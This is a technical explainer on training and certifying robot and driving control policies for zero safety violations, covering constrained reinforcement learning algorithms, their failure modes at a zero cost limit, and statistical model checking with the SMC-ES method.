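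Whether a crash is preventable depends on when the scenario begins. Suppose a pedestrian steps out 15 meters ahead of the car from the braking example, which needs 40 meters to stop from 20 meters per second. A test that begins at this moment would treat the collision as unavoidable. If the scenario begins earlier, when the parked cars that hide the pedestrian come into view, a policy can prevent the collision by slowing to 12 meters per second, a speed from which the car can stop in 14.4 meters.

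In June 2026, a UN forum on vehicle standards adopted what UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. The two parallel texts, a UN Regulation and a Global Technical Regulation, belong to different international agreements. The UN Regulation is not yet in force. According to a notice from the United Nations (2026) dated 30 July, it counts as adopted unless more than one-fifth of the contracting parties object within six months, by the end of January 2027.

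The central principle of the January draft of the Global Technical Regulation is that a system must be free from unreasonable safety risk and drive at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver", according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). A machine with faster reactions might exceed this minimum by preventing some collisions that no person could.

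Drafts of the new rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, a safety case and on-road monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests, according to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). A safety case is a documented argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough. The rules do not list every scenario in which a vehicle must succeed. The law firm Sidley also notes, in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), that the draft Global Technical Regulation does not depend on explicit performance metrics. Draft guidance for both texts, which GlobalAutoRegs lists as *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations*, covers operational design domains and performance in nominal, critical and failure situations.

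In effect, each manufacturer has to propose its own set of scenarios and defend it. This is sensible for open roads, where nobody could write a complete list. But ruling out only "unreasonable" risk still allows some failures, and two manufacturers may set different limits.

### Training on crashes that no policy can avoid

Unsolvable scenarios can also harm training. Developers often train driving policies on simulated dangers because real accidents are too rare to supply enough examples. A scenario generator changes the path of another vehicle to make a collision more likely. *From Attacks to Curricula* (Mei, Nie and colleagues, 2026) defines a scenario as solvable if at least one policy can get through it safely. Generators that only maximize collisions also produce unsolvable scenarios, such as one where a car swerves into the policy's vehicle from the next lane and leaves it nowhere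 to go.

In these cases the policy receives a large penalty whatever it does, so it can't learn from the penalty which action was better. Mei and colleagues, citing earlier research, argue that training in such cases makes policies drive too cautiously and can even make learning collapse. The policy then completes fewer of its routes in ordinary traffic.

Mei and colleagues trained the generator to produce solvable dangers more often. They reconstructed 480 real traffic scenes, each nine seconds long, in a simulator and generated 32 possible paths for the other vehicle in each scene. A rule-based expert driver then attempted each variant, which counted as solvable if the driver completed at least 85% of its route without a collision. They used pairs of better and worse paths to adjust the generator, and the number of unsolvable variants fell from 606 to 20. The variants remained dangerous,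 since the shortest time to collision still averaged about 0.58 seconds.

The full method also predicts which scenarios the current policy will fail and selects those more often for training. It reduced training steps by up to 40.6% and lowered the collision rate in normal and adversarial traffic. Because it changes both the generator and the selection of scenarios, these gains cannot be attributed to removing unsolvable scenarios alone.

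The expert's success is also an imperfect test of whether a scenario is solvable. The expert is given the other vehicles' future paths, so it may avoid a crash that no policy without this information could foresee. It also follows fixed rules, so it may fail where a better driver would succeed.

One unsolvable scenario is enough to prevent *SMC-ES* from succeeding, because the algorithm adds every failure it finds to its training set and accepts only policies with zero violations on the whole set. If the tank's training set included the start at 6 followed by eleven upward pushes, no amount of training would produce an acceptable policy. An engineer can recognize this case by replaying the scenario with the pump at full power throughout.

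## Training a policy to zero violations

Training may not find a safe policy even when one exists. Parts of the standard algorithms for constrained reinforcement learning stop working when the cost limit is set to zero, which is the obvious way to train for zero violations.

### A multiplier that can only rise

Lagrangian methods turn the constraint into a penalty. Let J_R be a policy's average total reward, J_C its average total cost and d the limit. Training looks for a policy that maximises

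J_R − λ(J_C − d)

The multiplier λ is the price of one unit of cost. After each batch of episodes the algorithm adjusts it, with a learning rate α:

λ ← max{0, λ + α(J_C − d)}

With d = 25, an average cost of 40 raises λ and an average cost of 10 lowers it, so λ can come back down if it gets too high. With d = 0, the adjustment is αJ_C, which is never negative, so λ rises after every batch that contains a violation and otherwise stays the same. Wagner and colleagues point out that the result then depends heavily on the starting value. The policy may remain unsafe if λ starts low, or permanently overcautious if it starts high.

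Suppose a robot gains s in reward by driving s faster, and its average violation is s², because higher speed makes violations more frequent and larger. With a penalty multiplier λ, the best policy maximises s − λs², so s = 1/(2λ). This is positive for every finite λ, so no finite multiplier removes the violations completely. If λ starts at 1 and the step size α is 0.035, λ reaches only about 3 after 1,000 updates, and s is still 0.17. Getting s down to 0.01 would take almost 5 million updates.

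Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, did the opposite and started the multiplier at 1,000 in two simple tasks. The policies respected the constraint but earned substantially less reward, even though the limits were above zero and the multiplier could fall again. A fixed penalty was just as hard to set. When a four-legged robot was trained to run in a circle, a penalty coefficient of 1 led to massive violations, while with a coefficient of 5 the robot never learned to earn any reward.

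In *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Ganai, Gong and colleagues found that PPO-Lagrangian with a violation limit of zero had few violations but almost no reward on four tasks.

For a fixed policy, the mathematically ideal multiplier jumps from zero to its maximum as the average cost crosses the limit. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) replaces this jump with a smooth response. Other methods use a neural network to give each state its own multiplier, but according to *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), this amplifies the oscillations that the simple version already has.

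### The recovery step

Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), introduced by Achiam and colleagues, calculates its multiplier from scratch at every update. It looks for the policy with the highest estimated reward among those that satisfy the cost limit and lie in a trust region, a set of policies that behave much like the current one. CPO measures the difference in behavior by the KL divergence between the old and new action probabilities, averaged over the states the current policy visits.

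Sometimes no policy in the trust region satisfies the limit. CPO then takes a recovery step, which changes the policy's parameters θ to

θ − √(2δ / (bᵀH⁻¹b)) H⁻¹b

b is the gradient of the average cost, H measures how much each parameter change alters the policy's behavior, and δ is the size of the trust region. The formula has no reward term, and the step goes to the edge of the region in the direction that lowers the cost fastest.

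Recovery is temporary when the limit is positive, but it can go on forever when the limit is zero, as Wagner and colleagues show with a two-decision example. In concrete terms, a robot stands outside a room and earns a reward of 1 if it enters. Inside, it can keep its arm still, which is safe, or swing it, which hits someone. The best safe policy always enters and never swings.

Let p be the probability of entering and q the probability of swinging the arm once inside. The average cost is pq. Suppose both probabilities start at one half:

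1. A cost of zero needs p = 0 or q = 0. The KL divergence from a policy that sometimes takes an action to one that never does is infinite, so no policy in the trust region has zero cost, and every update is a recovery step.
2. A recovery step makes pq as small as possible. Raising p would increase the cost and also use up part of the permitted change, so p never rises.
3. The reward therefore never exceeds half of what the best safe policy earns.

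The robot ends up entering less than half the time. With very small steps and no discounting, p(1 − q)/(1 − p) stays constant during recovery. It starts at 0.5, so when q reaches zero, p is one third. The robot then hits no one, but it stays outside two times out of three.

Real implementations of CPO use estimates and linear approximations, so they can leave recovery even at a zero limit. Their guarantee is also loose. Achiam and colleagues prove that the discounted cost after an update exceeds the limit by at most √(2δ)γε/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor and ε is the largest change in expected cost, in any state, from following the new policy for one step. With the common values δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, this bound is 1,400 times ε. Later algorithms still include a recovery step. In *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2024), this step is meant only to lower the cost,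 while in *Constrained Proximal Policy Optimization* (2023) it is also meant to preserve reward.

### Asking for part of the possible reduction

SB-TRPO, which Wagner, Kanwar and Ong first posted in December 2025, has no separate recovery phase. Every update must lower the cost by a fraction β of the largest reduction available in the trust region, and it can use whatever freedom is left to raise the reward. With β = 1 the method is essentially CPO at a limit of zero. Wagner and colleagues use β = 0.75. One update works as follows:

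1. Run the current policy for 20,000 time steps and estimate the gradients of reward and cost.
2. Compute two candidate steps of the permitted size. The reward step raises the reward most, and the cost step lowers the cost most.
3. Let a be the amount by which the reward step would raise the cost, and b the amount by which the cost step would lower it. The required reduction is βb.
4. Mix the two, giving the cost step a weight of μ = (a + βb)/(a + b) and the reward step the rest. If the reward step alone achieves the required reduction, μ is zero.
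5. Shorten the mixed step until the measured change in behavior is within the trust region and the estimated cost has not risen.

If the reward step would raise the cost by 2, the cost step would lower it by 4, and the required reduction is 3, then the weight on the cost step is (2 + 3)/(2 + 4) = 5/6. The mixed step changes the cost by 2/6 − 20/6 = −3.

Wagner and colleagues prove that, for any β below 1, the policies approach the lowest achievable cost and the highest reward achievable at that cost. The theorem assumes that there are finitely many states and actions and that the ideal update is solved exactly, without sampling error or the mixing shortcut. A second theorem covers the mixed step, but it guarantees only local progress, and only with exact gradients and sufficiently small steps. Even then, the reward is guaranteed not to fall only if the cost step does not itself lower the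 reward.

The difference matters in the room example. With β = 0.75, small steps and no discounting, the ideal update immediately raises the probability of entering. The mixed step first lowers it, from 0.5 to about 0.43, and begins to raise it only when the probability of swinging the arm has dropped to about 0.1. The mixed step still gets past the point where CPO is stuck.

### Tests with a limit of zero

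Wagner and colleagues compared SB-TRPO with ten existing algorithms on seven Safety-Gymnasium tasks. They set the cost limit to zero for all ten and trained every algorithm with five random seeds, for 2 × 10⁷ time steps each. In the Circle tasks a robot circles inside a boundary, in the Push tasks it pushes a box to a target, and in the Goal tasks it drives to a target among hazards. The Velocity tasks have a speed limit. "Point" and "Car" are two types of robot.

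The table gives the share of episodes without a violation and, in brackets, the average reward when episodes with a violation count as zero:

| Task | SB-TRPO | CPO | TRPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car Circle | 0.99 (7.5) | 0.99 (0.96) | 0.81 (11) |
| Point Push | 0.79 (0.33) | 0.77 (−1.2) | 0.78 (−0.49) |
| Car Push | 0.71 (0.38) | 0.93 (−1.3) | 0.89 (−0.19) |
| Point Goal | 0.68 (1.6) | 0.86 (−1.3) | 0.79 (0.09) |
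| Car Goal | 0.66 (1.4) | 0.82 (−0.73) | 0.75 (0.23) |
| Hopper Velocity | 1.0 (860) | 1.0 (880) | 0.60 (72) |
| Swimmer Velocity | 0.98 (48) | 0.99 (−3.8) | 0.33 (1.3) |

SB-TRPO is the only one of the three with a positive reward on every task, but on the Goal tasks about a third of its episodes contain a violation. The average cost on these tasks is 18 per episode, or more than 50 per episode with a violation, so the violations are more than brief touches.

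CPO is safer on the Goal and Car Push tasks, but its negative rewards suggest that this is because it avoids the task. Videos of Car Goal show it staying away from the area where the task takes place, and on Car Circle it moves back and forth near the center. Its updates were mostly perpendicular to the reward gradient or pointed against it, which is consistent with long periods of recovery. However, on Hopper Velocity CPO had no recorded violations and slightly more reward than SB-TRPO, so recovery does not always lead to low reward.

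TRPO-Lagrangian's share of 0.60 on Hopper Velocity has a standard deviation of 0.5 across seeds. A spread this large is possible only if some runs were almost always safe and others almost never. One would expect such instability from a Lagrange multiplier that cannot decrease, although the test does not isolate the cause.

Among the eleven algorithms, C-TRPO, a relative of CPO, reached the highest share on any Goal task, 0.89, with a reward of −1.9. All these figures come from the last 50 episodes of training, when the policies were still sampling actions from a normal distribution. A finished policy would normally use the mean action instead, and its violation rate could be higher or lower.

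### What a limit of 15 did

For four of the existing algorithms, Wagner and colleagues' higher limit of 15 changed the share of episodes without a violation as follows:

| Algorithm | Car Circle | Point Goal | Swimmer Velocity |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.81 → 0.44 | 0.79 → 0.82 | 0.33 → 0.00 |
| CPO | 0.99 → 0.54 | 0.86 → 0.69 | 0.99 → 0.001 |
| RCPO | 0.90 → 0.61 | 0.85 → 0.71 | 0.67 → 0.00 |
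| C-TRPO | 0.97 → 0.69 | 0.88 → 0.66 | 0.97 → 0.01 |

On Swimmer Velocity, safe episodes nearly disappeared. On Car Circle, the allowance raised the reward from safe episodes from 0.96 to 8.3 for CPO and from 0.54 to 11 for C-TRPO. Wagner and colleagues' conclusion that the allowance earned little extra reward on the easier tasks therefore holds there only for the two Lagrangian methods, TRPO-Lagrangian and RCPO. On Point Goal, C-TRPO with a limit of 15 had a share of 0.66 and a reward of 1.2, close to SB-TRPO's results.

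A positive limit can therefore keep an algorithm from getting stuck in recovery, but the right limit varies with the task. Wagner and colleagues estimate that learning needs a limit of about 17 on the hardest navigation tasks, while a limit well below 1 is enough on the Circle and Velocity tasks. SB-TRPO replaces the limit with a parameter β, which they could keep at 0.75 for every task.

Varying β between 0.6 and 0.9 also moved the policies along an almost straight line from more reward to more safety. Under the convergence theorem, every β below 1 leads to the same final cost and reward, so these policies had not reached the limit the theorem describes.

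### Making the remaining budget part of the state

*Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) changes the environment but not the learning algorithm. It adds the remaining budget z to the state. z starts at d and decreases with every unsafe step. The policy receives its normal reward while z is at least zero, and a fixed penalty n at every step once z is negative.

If the penalty n were infinite, any policy with a finite expected penalty would stay within the budget with probability one. Computers need a finite n, so a policy that occasionally exceeds the budget can still have a higher expected return. Suppose a shortcut earns 1 extra unit of reward per episode and breaks the budget in one episode out of 10,000. The total penalty in that episode must exceed 10,000 to outweigh the extra reward. When Sootla and colleagues varied n on a task with two linked pendulums, raising it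 from 0 to 100 reduced the number of episodes over budget, but raising it to 10,000 or 100,000 increased the number again. They attribute the increase to numerical problems, since the ordinary costs in the task lie between 0 and 1.

With a zero budget the method also loses its main advantage. A policy that observes it has 3 of 40 units left can become more careful, but at d = 0 the value of z stays at zero until the first violation, so it gives no warning. The published software also divides z by d, which is undefined at d = 0. The main tests used budgets between 10 and 80. On a single pendulum with a budget of 30, every test episode stayed within the budget, while CPO and the Lagrangian methods exceeded it in some episodes. On a Safety Gym navigation task, a few episodes still exceeded the budget. The method controlled individual episodes much better than a limit on the average does, but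 the budgets in these tests allowed some unsafe steps. It is still used, for example as a baseline in *PowerZooJax* (2026), a benchmark for power systems.

### Learning which states are still safe

The algorithms described so far learn from violations after they happen. Other methods first learn the states from which a violation is still avoidable. The backward calculation found these states for the tank.

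Ganai and colleagues' method, RESPO, trains a neural network to estimate p(s), the probability that even the safest policy will violate a constraint later if it starts from state s. The network's target is 1 in an unsafe state and otherwise γp(s′), where s′ is the next state and γ is slightly below 1. The policy then minimises

(−V + λV_C)(1 − p) + V_C p

where V is the expected future reward and V_C the expected future cost. Where p is close to zero, this is the usual Lagrangian trade-off. Where p is close to one, reward no longer counts and the policy only tries to reduce the damage. The multiplier still cannot fall, but it grows in proportion to 1 − p, so violations that no policy could have prevented hardly push it up. The factor γ has a drawback, because it makes distant dangers look smaller. With γ = 0.99, a certain violation 100 steps away appears as a probability of 0.37.

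RESPO had no violations on a task with a running robot and a low but nonzero level of violation on several others. The proof of convergence covers finite models and guarantees only a locally optimal policy. The proof also requires the network for p to learn more slowly than the policy but faster than λ. When Ganai and colleagues made that network learn ten or a hundred times faster or slower, the reward dropped.

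*Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wang and Zhang, November 2026) presents a method that learns from recorded data without running the system. It starts with all states that are safe now. In each round, a recorded transition counts as a success if it involves no violation and ends in a state that remained after the previous round. A network estimates the chance of success from each state, and the method removes states with an estimate below 0.1. The backward calculation for the tank is the exact version of this procedure.

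For a simulated car steering around an obstacle, an accurate numerical solution was available to compare with the learned set. The two overlapped by 99.3%, but the method classified 0.42% of the unsafe states as safe. The set from FISOR, an older method, overlapped with the numerical solution by only 94.5% because FISOR rejected many safe states, but it accepted no unsafe ones. FISOR's errors are preferable under the zero-violation standard, because one wrongly accepted state can be enough to cause a violation.

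Wang and Zhang's policies kept the average cost within the limit of 10 on each of 17 robot and driving tasks. They report cost as a fraction of that limit, and on five tasks the figure was 0.00. Each figure is a rounded average over 60 episodes, so if an unsafe step costs 1, there could still have been two unsafe steps across the 60 episodes. On the other twelve tasks the cost was positive, up to about 1.1 per episode. Their theorem on recovering the safe set assumes that transitions are deterministic and that safe continuations are common enough in the data.

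### Replacing unsafe actions at run time

A filter checks each action before it is carried out and replaces any that could lead to a violation. For the tank with pushes of up to 1.0, it would allow any action that brings the water to between 3 and 7 before the next push. If the network chooses to add 1 unit at a level of 6.5, the filter reduces this to 0.5, and the level stays between 2 and 8 however badly the network has learned. The guarantee depends on the model, which here covers the size of the pushes, the pump's capacity and an accurate reading of the level. If a push of 1.2 is possible, the water can rise to 8.2 with the same filter. Wagner and colleagues note that such filters typically need accurate models of the dynamics and can require a lot of computation, but they still recommend pairing their own policies with safeguards like these. Wang and Zhang use a learned filter instead.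 If their network gives an action a safety score below 0.99, the system chooses the action with the lowest predicted cost from ten candidates, none of which has to pass the check.

Training can reach zero violations when the policy has a reliable protective action. *Safety-Focused Reinforcement Learning Using Risk-Sensitive Coupled Control* (Lin, Moothedath and Borkar, 2026) reports a violation probability of exactly zero on two navigation tasks, calculated from the transition probabilities rather than estimated from test runs. RESPO and a related method had high violation probabilities on the same tasks. However, the models are small, with 23 and 170 states, and both include a "Shield" mode that blocks dangerous moves, so the algorithm only had to learn when to use it.

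### Why training stops short of zero

Without such a shield, every algorithm Wagner and colleagues used had no recorded violations on some speed-limit tasks but had violations in at least a tenth of episodes on the Goal tasks. Tetteh and Fleming found the same divide between locomotion and navigation in the worst tenth of episodes. Speeding is easy to correct because the robot can slow down at any moment and the cost appears on the same step as the violation. A navigating robot meets a new arrangement of hazards in each episode and incurs a cost only on contact. It incurs no cost whether it narrowly misses a hazard or passes at a safe distance, so the data contain no sign of a near miss.

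As a policy improves, it also produces fewer violations to learn from. A batch of 20,000 steps contains 20 episodes of 1,000 steps. If each episode has a 1% chance of a violation, the chance that a batch contains none is 0.99²⁰, or 82%. At 0.1% it is 98%. In SB-TRPO's main version, a batch without violations gives an estimated cost gradient of zero, so the update is based on reward alone. Several such updates in a row can move the policy back towards unsafe behaviour. Wagner and colleagues saw this on Car Circle, where policies with almost no cost sometimes became temporarily unsafe again.

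This explains the last percent better than it explains the Goal tasks, where six or seven episodes in each batch of 20 still contain a violation. Noise is a more likely cause there, since a handful of collisions gives a poor estimate of which of several thousand actions to change. The method of estimating gradients certainly matters. When Wagner and colleagues used a second neural network to predict future rewards and costs, the share of safe episodes on Car Goal fell from 0.66 to 0.40 at the same β, although the reward rose. Training may also have ended too early. On another navigation task, SB-TRPO kept improving in both reward and safety when they extended the run by 125%.

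Achiam and colleagues made the cost more informative by adding a learned estimate of the probability of entering an unsafe state soon, so that near misses counted too. This almost completely made up for CPO's approximation errors, though the limit in their tests was above zero. Larger batches would also help, but the number of episodes needed to see one violation is inversely proportional to its probability. With either remedy, the algorithm still discards each failure after the update in which it occurs, whereas *SMC-ES* keeps the failing scenarios.

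## Certifying a policy by testing it on random scenarios

A robot whose starting position can vary continuously has infinitely many scenarios, so no one can simulate them all. Curcio and colleagues instead draw scenarios at random from the environment model and accept a policy only if it violates no constraint in any of them. Passing this test certifies, with confidence 1 − δ, that the policy's probability of violating a constraint is at most ε. Computer scientists call this method statistical model checking.

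### A test that allows no failures

Suppose a policy's violation probability p is above ε. It gets through one random scenario safely with probability 1 − p, and through N independent ones with probability (1 − p)^N, which is less than (1 − ε)^N. The tester chooses N so that (1 − ε)^N is at most δ. Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − ε), which is negative, gives

N ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − ε)

For ε = δ = 1%, the right-hand side is 458.2, so the test needs 459 scenarios.

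| Limit ε on the violation probability | Runs for δ = 1% | Runs for δ = one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44 | 132 |
| 1% | 459 | 1,375 |
| 0.1% | 4,603 | 13,809 |
| 0.01% | 46,050 | 138,149 |

The number of runs is close to ln(1/δ)/ε, so it grows much faster when the limit ε is lowered than when the confidence is raised. Making ε ten times smaller multiplies the number of runs by ten, while reducing δ from 0.01 to 0.000001 only triples it.

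The formula does not depend on the system or the size of the neural network, so a tank with one state variable and a quadrotor with twelve both need 459 runs. However, the scenarios must be independent draws from the environment model, and the policy must be final before the tester draws them. A policy trained on the 459 test scenarios might handle only those.

A test can also tolerate some failures if it is longer. If k of N test scenarios fail, Paccagnan, Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Pick-to-Learn for Systems and Control*, take as the upper limit on the violation probability the value of ε that solves

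Σ (N choose i) εⁱ (1 − ε)^(N−i) = δ, with i running from 0 to k.

The left-hand side is the probability of at most k failures when the violation probability is ε. Setting k = 0 gives the earlier formula. Allowing one failure raises the number of runs from 459 to 662, but makes a good policy more likely to pass. A policy with a violation probability of 0.1% passes the 459-run test 63% of the time and the 662-run test 86% of the time. Curcio and colleagues allow no failures, in keeping with the zero-violation standard.

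Many tools get this calculation wrong. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2025), in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, surveyed the methods in use and found that many produce incorrect results more often than they claim, often because they approximate the binomial distribution by a normal one. The textbook version estimates the violation probability as

p̂ ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/N),

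where p̂ is the observed share of failures and z depends on the confidence level. After 459 runs without a failure p̂ is zero, and the interval shrinks to the single value zero, as if the test had ruled out failures altogether. Budde and colleagues recommend the Clopper-Pearson interval, which uses the exact binomial distribution. With it, estimating an arbitrary probability to within one percentage point at 95% confidence takes up to 9,701 runs. At the same confidence, a test without failures needs only 299 runs to show that the violation probability is at most 1%.

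In the *SMC-ES* test, a policy fails a scenario if it violates a constraint or earns less than a minimum reward that the algorithm fixed before the test. A tester could also take the minimum from the results. If the tester uses the lowest reward from 459 test runs, then with 99% confidence the policy earns at least that much in at least 99% of scenarios. This is a simple case of conformal prediction, a set of methods that Paccagnan and colleagues describe for turning a sample of scores into a limit on future ones.

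### What a pass means for the tank

The 99% means that a policy with a violation probability above 1% passes the test less than once in a hundred attempts. It does not mean that a policy that has passed has a 99% chance of being good, because if someone submitted only bad policies, every policy that passed would be bad.

At H = 11 the tank's policy is almost certain to pass. Its violation probability is 2 × 10⁻¹¹, so the chance of a failure in 459 runs is about one in 100 million, and even in a million runs it is only one in 50,000. The certificate would be correct, because the violation probability is below 1%, but the policy is still unsafe under the zero-violation standard.

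Lowering ε to 2 × 10⁻¹¹ would require 230 billion runs without a failure. That may be possible for a tank, which takes little arithmetic to simulate, but a robot simulator that completed 1,000 episodes per second would need more than seven years. A search guided towards failures can find the eleven pushes much sooner than random draws can.

A limit of 1% is also not especially low for a machine in daily use. A robot that runs 100 episodes a day at this limit may fall once a day.

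### Train, test, add the failures, repeat

Curcio and colleagues build the test into the training. Their algorithm, SMC-ES, works with a finite set of scenarios, written Σ:

1. Fill Σ with a few starting states, chosen by drawing many and keeping the most representative.
2. Look for a policy whose violation cost is zero in every scenario in Σ and whose lowest reward in Σ is as high as possible.
3. Test this policy on new random scenarios.
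4. If it passes, return it. Otherwise add the counterexamples to Σ and go back to step 2, unless the computing budget has run out.

Step 2 uses an evolution strategy, which treats the simulator as a black box and needs no derivatives. It draws a random vector ζ as long as the list of network parameters θ, tries the two networks θ + σζ and θ − σζ, where σ is small, and gives each a fitness score h. After repeating this with many random vectors, it moves θ in the direction of the average of

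[h(θ + σζ) − h(θ − σζ)] ζ

A change that helps the robot therefore pulls θ towards it, and a harmful one pushes θ the opposite way.

With a single constraint, the fitness is

h = J − λC − (μ/2)C²

where J is the reward, C is the violation cost, and the algorithm adjusts λ and μ as it goes. This is again a price on violations, but SMC-ES uses it only to steer the search. It saves a policy as a solution only if C is exactly zero in all of Σ, whatever the fitness.

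Σ grows with every failed test, so simulating every scenario in Σ for each trial network would soon take too long. SMC-ES therefore estimates the direction from the worst scenarios only. It leaves out a scenario if another one is worse in both reward and violations. Suppose a policy earns 100 without a violation in scenario A, 90 with a violation of 0.4 in B, and 120 with a violation of 0.6 in C. The algorithm drops A, since B is worse on both counts. It keeps B for its low reward and C for its large violation.

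The first round of training averages over these scenarios and takes large steps. After a failed test, the algorithm takes smaller steps and scores each network by its lowest reward and largest violation. It also lowers the promised reward slightly before each test, so that a policy does not fail because of a tiny shortfall.

In the tank example, such a loop tends to stop at an unsafe policy when the reward favors a high water level. Suppose the horizon is ten steps. Training raises the pump's target as far as Σ allows, which leaves no margin beyond the scenarios in Σ. If Σ contains at most two upward pushes in a row, the best target is 6.6, from which two pushes take the water to exactly 8.0. Three in a row cause an overflow, which happens in about 0.6% of scenarios, and a 459-run test finds such a scenario about nine times out of ten. The algorithm adds it to Σ, and the target drops to 6.4.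 An overflow now takes four pushes in a row, so the violation probability is about 0.05%, and the policy passes the test roughly four times out of five. The loop then returns a policy that is unsafe at H = 10, although a target of 5 would have been safe in every scenario.

Esposito and colleagues had alternated between optimisation and testing in the same way for industrial control systems. Their model had 152 continuous and 38 discrete state variables, and the method found designs with very tight guarantees within a few hours on an ordinary workstation. It also identified the best available trade-offs between two performance measures.

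### How the certified policies performed

Before certifying their own policies, Curcio and colleagues tested 25 official ones from RL Baselines3 Zoo, a public collection of trained policies. The policies' developers had used seven standard algorithms to train them to control the simulated robots Humanoid, Ant, Walker2d and Hopper. The test covered only safety, with ε = δ = 1%. Six policies passed, four for Hopper and one each for Ant and Walker2d, but none of the four for Humanoid did.

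The other 19 policies are unsafe under the zero-violation standard, because each failed in at least one scenario. But some of them may violate the constraint in 1% of scenarios or fewer. A policy that violates it in 0.5% of scenarios would fail a 459-run test 90% of the time.

SMC-ES produced policies that passed on all four robots. The table compares their verified minimum rewards with the best average that Curcio and colleagues collected from recent papers:

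| Task | SMC-ES, verified minimum | Best published average |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 12,240 | 11,888 |
| Ant | 6,505 | 10,133 |
| Walker2d | 6,482 | 7,397 |
| Hopper | 3,763 | 4,104 |

These columns measure different things. With 99% confidence, the Humanoid policy earns at least 12,240 in at least 99% of scenarios. The published figures are averages over five to ten random seeds, taken at the best point in the last tenth of training, and an average can be high even if some episodes end in a fall. The Humanoid result is therefore stronger than its 3% lead suggests. On Ant, the verified minimum is 36% below the best average. Part of that gap comes from comparing a minimum with an average, but the safety requirement or a weaker optimiser could also contribute.

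On the six tasks with a speed limit, all the SMC-ES policies passed with zero violations. The robots that can fall also had to stay upright. The table sets them beside the safe learning algorithm with the fewest violations on each task, from the results that Ji and colleagues published for Safety-Gymnasium:

| Task | SMC-ES, verified minimum | Algorithm with the fewest violations | Its average reward | Its average violations |
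|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 6,288 | CPPO-PID | 6,621 | 0 |
| Ant | 3,016 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 3,157 | 3.63 |
| Walker2d | 3,099 | RCPO | 3,072 | 3.72 |
| Hopper | 1,574 | CUP | 1,716 | 5.37 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,956 | PPO-Lagrangian | 3,025 | 0 |
| Swimmer | 158 | PCPO | 60 | 17.31 |

The algorithms earned mostly similar rewards, so safety reduced reward only slightly on these tasks. Two of the other algorithms also averaged zero violations, but ten episodes without a violation show, at 99% confidence, only that a policy's violation probability is at most 37%.

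Noise in the sensors and motors reduced the Swimmer's verified minimum by 40%, from 157.55 to 93.74, the largest loss of any task. The loss was between 1% and 5% for Ant, Walker2d and HalfCheetah under a speed limit. Training with noise took more iterations but fewer tests before a policy passed. Curcio and colleagues attribute this to the noise, which makes a policy robust with fewer scenarios in Σ.

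The certified Humanoid policy took 16.6 hours on up to 1,000 processors. On a single processor, the same work would have taken about 10,900 hours, or 15 months. Standard algorithms trained a Humanoid policy in 5 to 20 hours on one graphics card, but without a guarantee. Policies for the other three walking robots took 7.5 to 8.7 hours each.

Adding processors brings diminishing returns. On HalfCheetah with a speed limit, the run took 4.05 hours on 128 cores, 1.36 hours on 512 and 1.02 hours on 1,024. Going from 512 to 1,024 cores saved only a quarter of the time because the machines spend much of the run sending network parameters to each other. Curcio and colleagues expect to remove most of this traffic by having each machine generate the random changes itself from a shared seed.

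### Testing one candidate after another

The figure of 459 runs applies to one test of one policy, but SMC-ES tests a new candidate in every round and returns the first one that passes. Suppose 20 candidates in a row each have a violation probability just above 1%. Each passes with probability just under 1%, so the chance that at least one passes is about 18%. In general, if the loop makes at most K tests at level δ, the probability that it returns a bad policy is at most Kδ, the sum of the error bounds for the individual tests.

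This is a worst case. A candidate that fails in 5% of scenarios passes 459 runs with a probability of 6 × 10⁻¹¹, so candidates this bad add almost nothing to the risk. But the loop keeps improving its candidates, and several may have failure rates just above the limit.

Curcio and colleagues define a solution as a policy and a minimum reward that meet the limit ε with probability at least 1 − δ. In Proposition 1, they claim that any policy and minimum reward the algorithm returns are such a solution. To prove this, they apply a theorem from Esposito and colleagues to the last test. As Curcio and colleagues quote it, the theorem concerns one fixed function, so it covers a policy chosen before its own test. But the loop selects its final policy because that policy passed, and the proof does not correct for the earlier tests, so it establishes a bound of δ for each test but not for the algorithm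 as a whole.

The guarantee for the older design method has the same form. *Methods and tools for design and verification of Intelligent Systems*, the doctoral thesis of Esposito's co-author Picchiami, states it with a single δ for the control that the loop finally returns. Such a guarantee is valid if the algorithm divides δ among its tests, but the theorem as quoted in *SMC-ES* does not include this division.

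Two members of the group, Esposito and Picchiami, had divided an error allowance in an earlier paper, *Formal Certification of Surrogate Models for Cyber-Physical Systems Verification*. They replaced a slow simulation of a drinking-water tank and its pump with a fast learned approximation. They estimated the error of the approximation and then used it to estimate how well the pump maintained the water level. Either estimate could be wrong, so they allowed error probabilities of 0.0049 and 0.01, which together stay below the 0.02 they had set for the final answer.

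For the published SMC-ES policies, the missing correction may make no practical difference. Curcio and colleagues write that each verified minimum required well over 1,000 consecutive successful runs, more than twice the necessary 459. A policy with a violation probability above 1% passes 1,000 consecutive runs with a probability below 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or 4.3 × 10⁻⁵. The loop could therefore make 231 tests of that length and keep the bound on its total error below 1%.

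A general repair is to make each test stricter than the one before. Let the k-th test use

δₖ = δ / (k(k + 1))

Since 1/(k(k + 1)) = 1/k − 1/(k + 1), the allowances for the first K tests add up to δ(1 − 1/(K + 1)). The total stays below δ however long the loop runs. With ε = δ = 1%, the tests have these lengths:

| Test | Error allowance δₖ | Runs without a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.5% | 528 |
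| 2nd | 0.17% | 637 |
| 20th | 0.0024% | 1,060 |
| 100th | 0.0001% | 1,376 |

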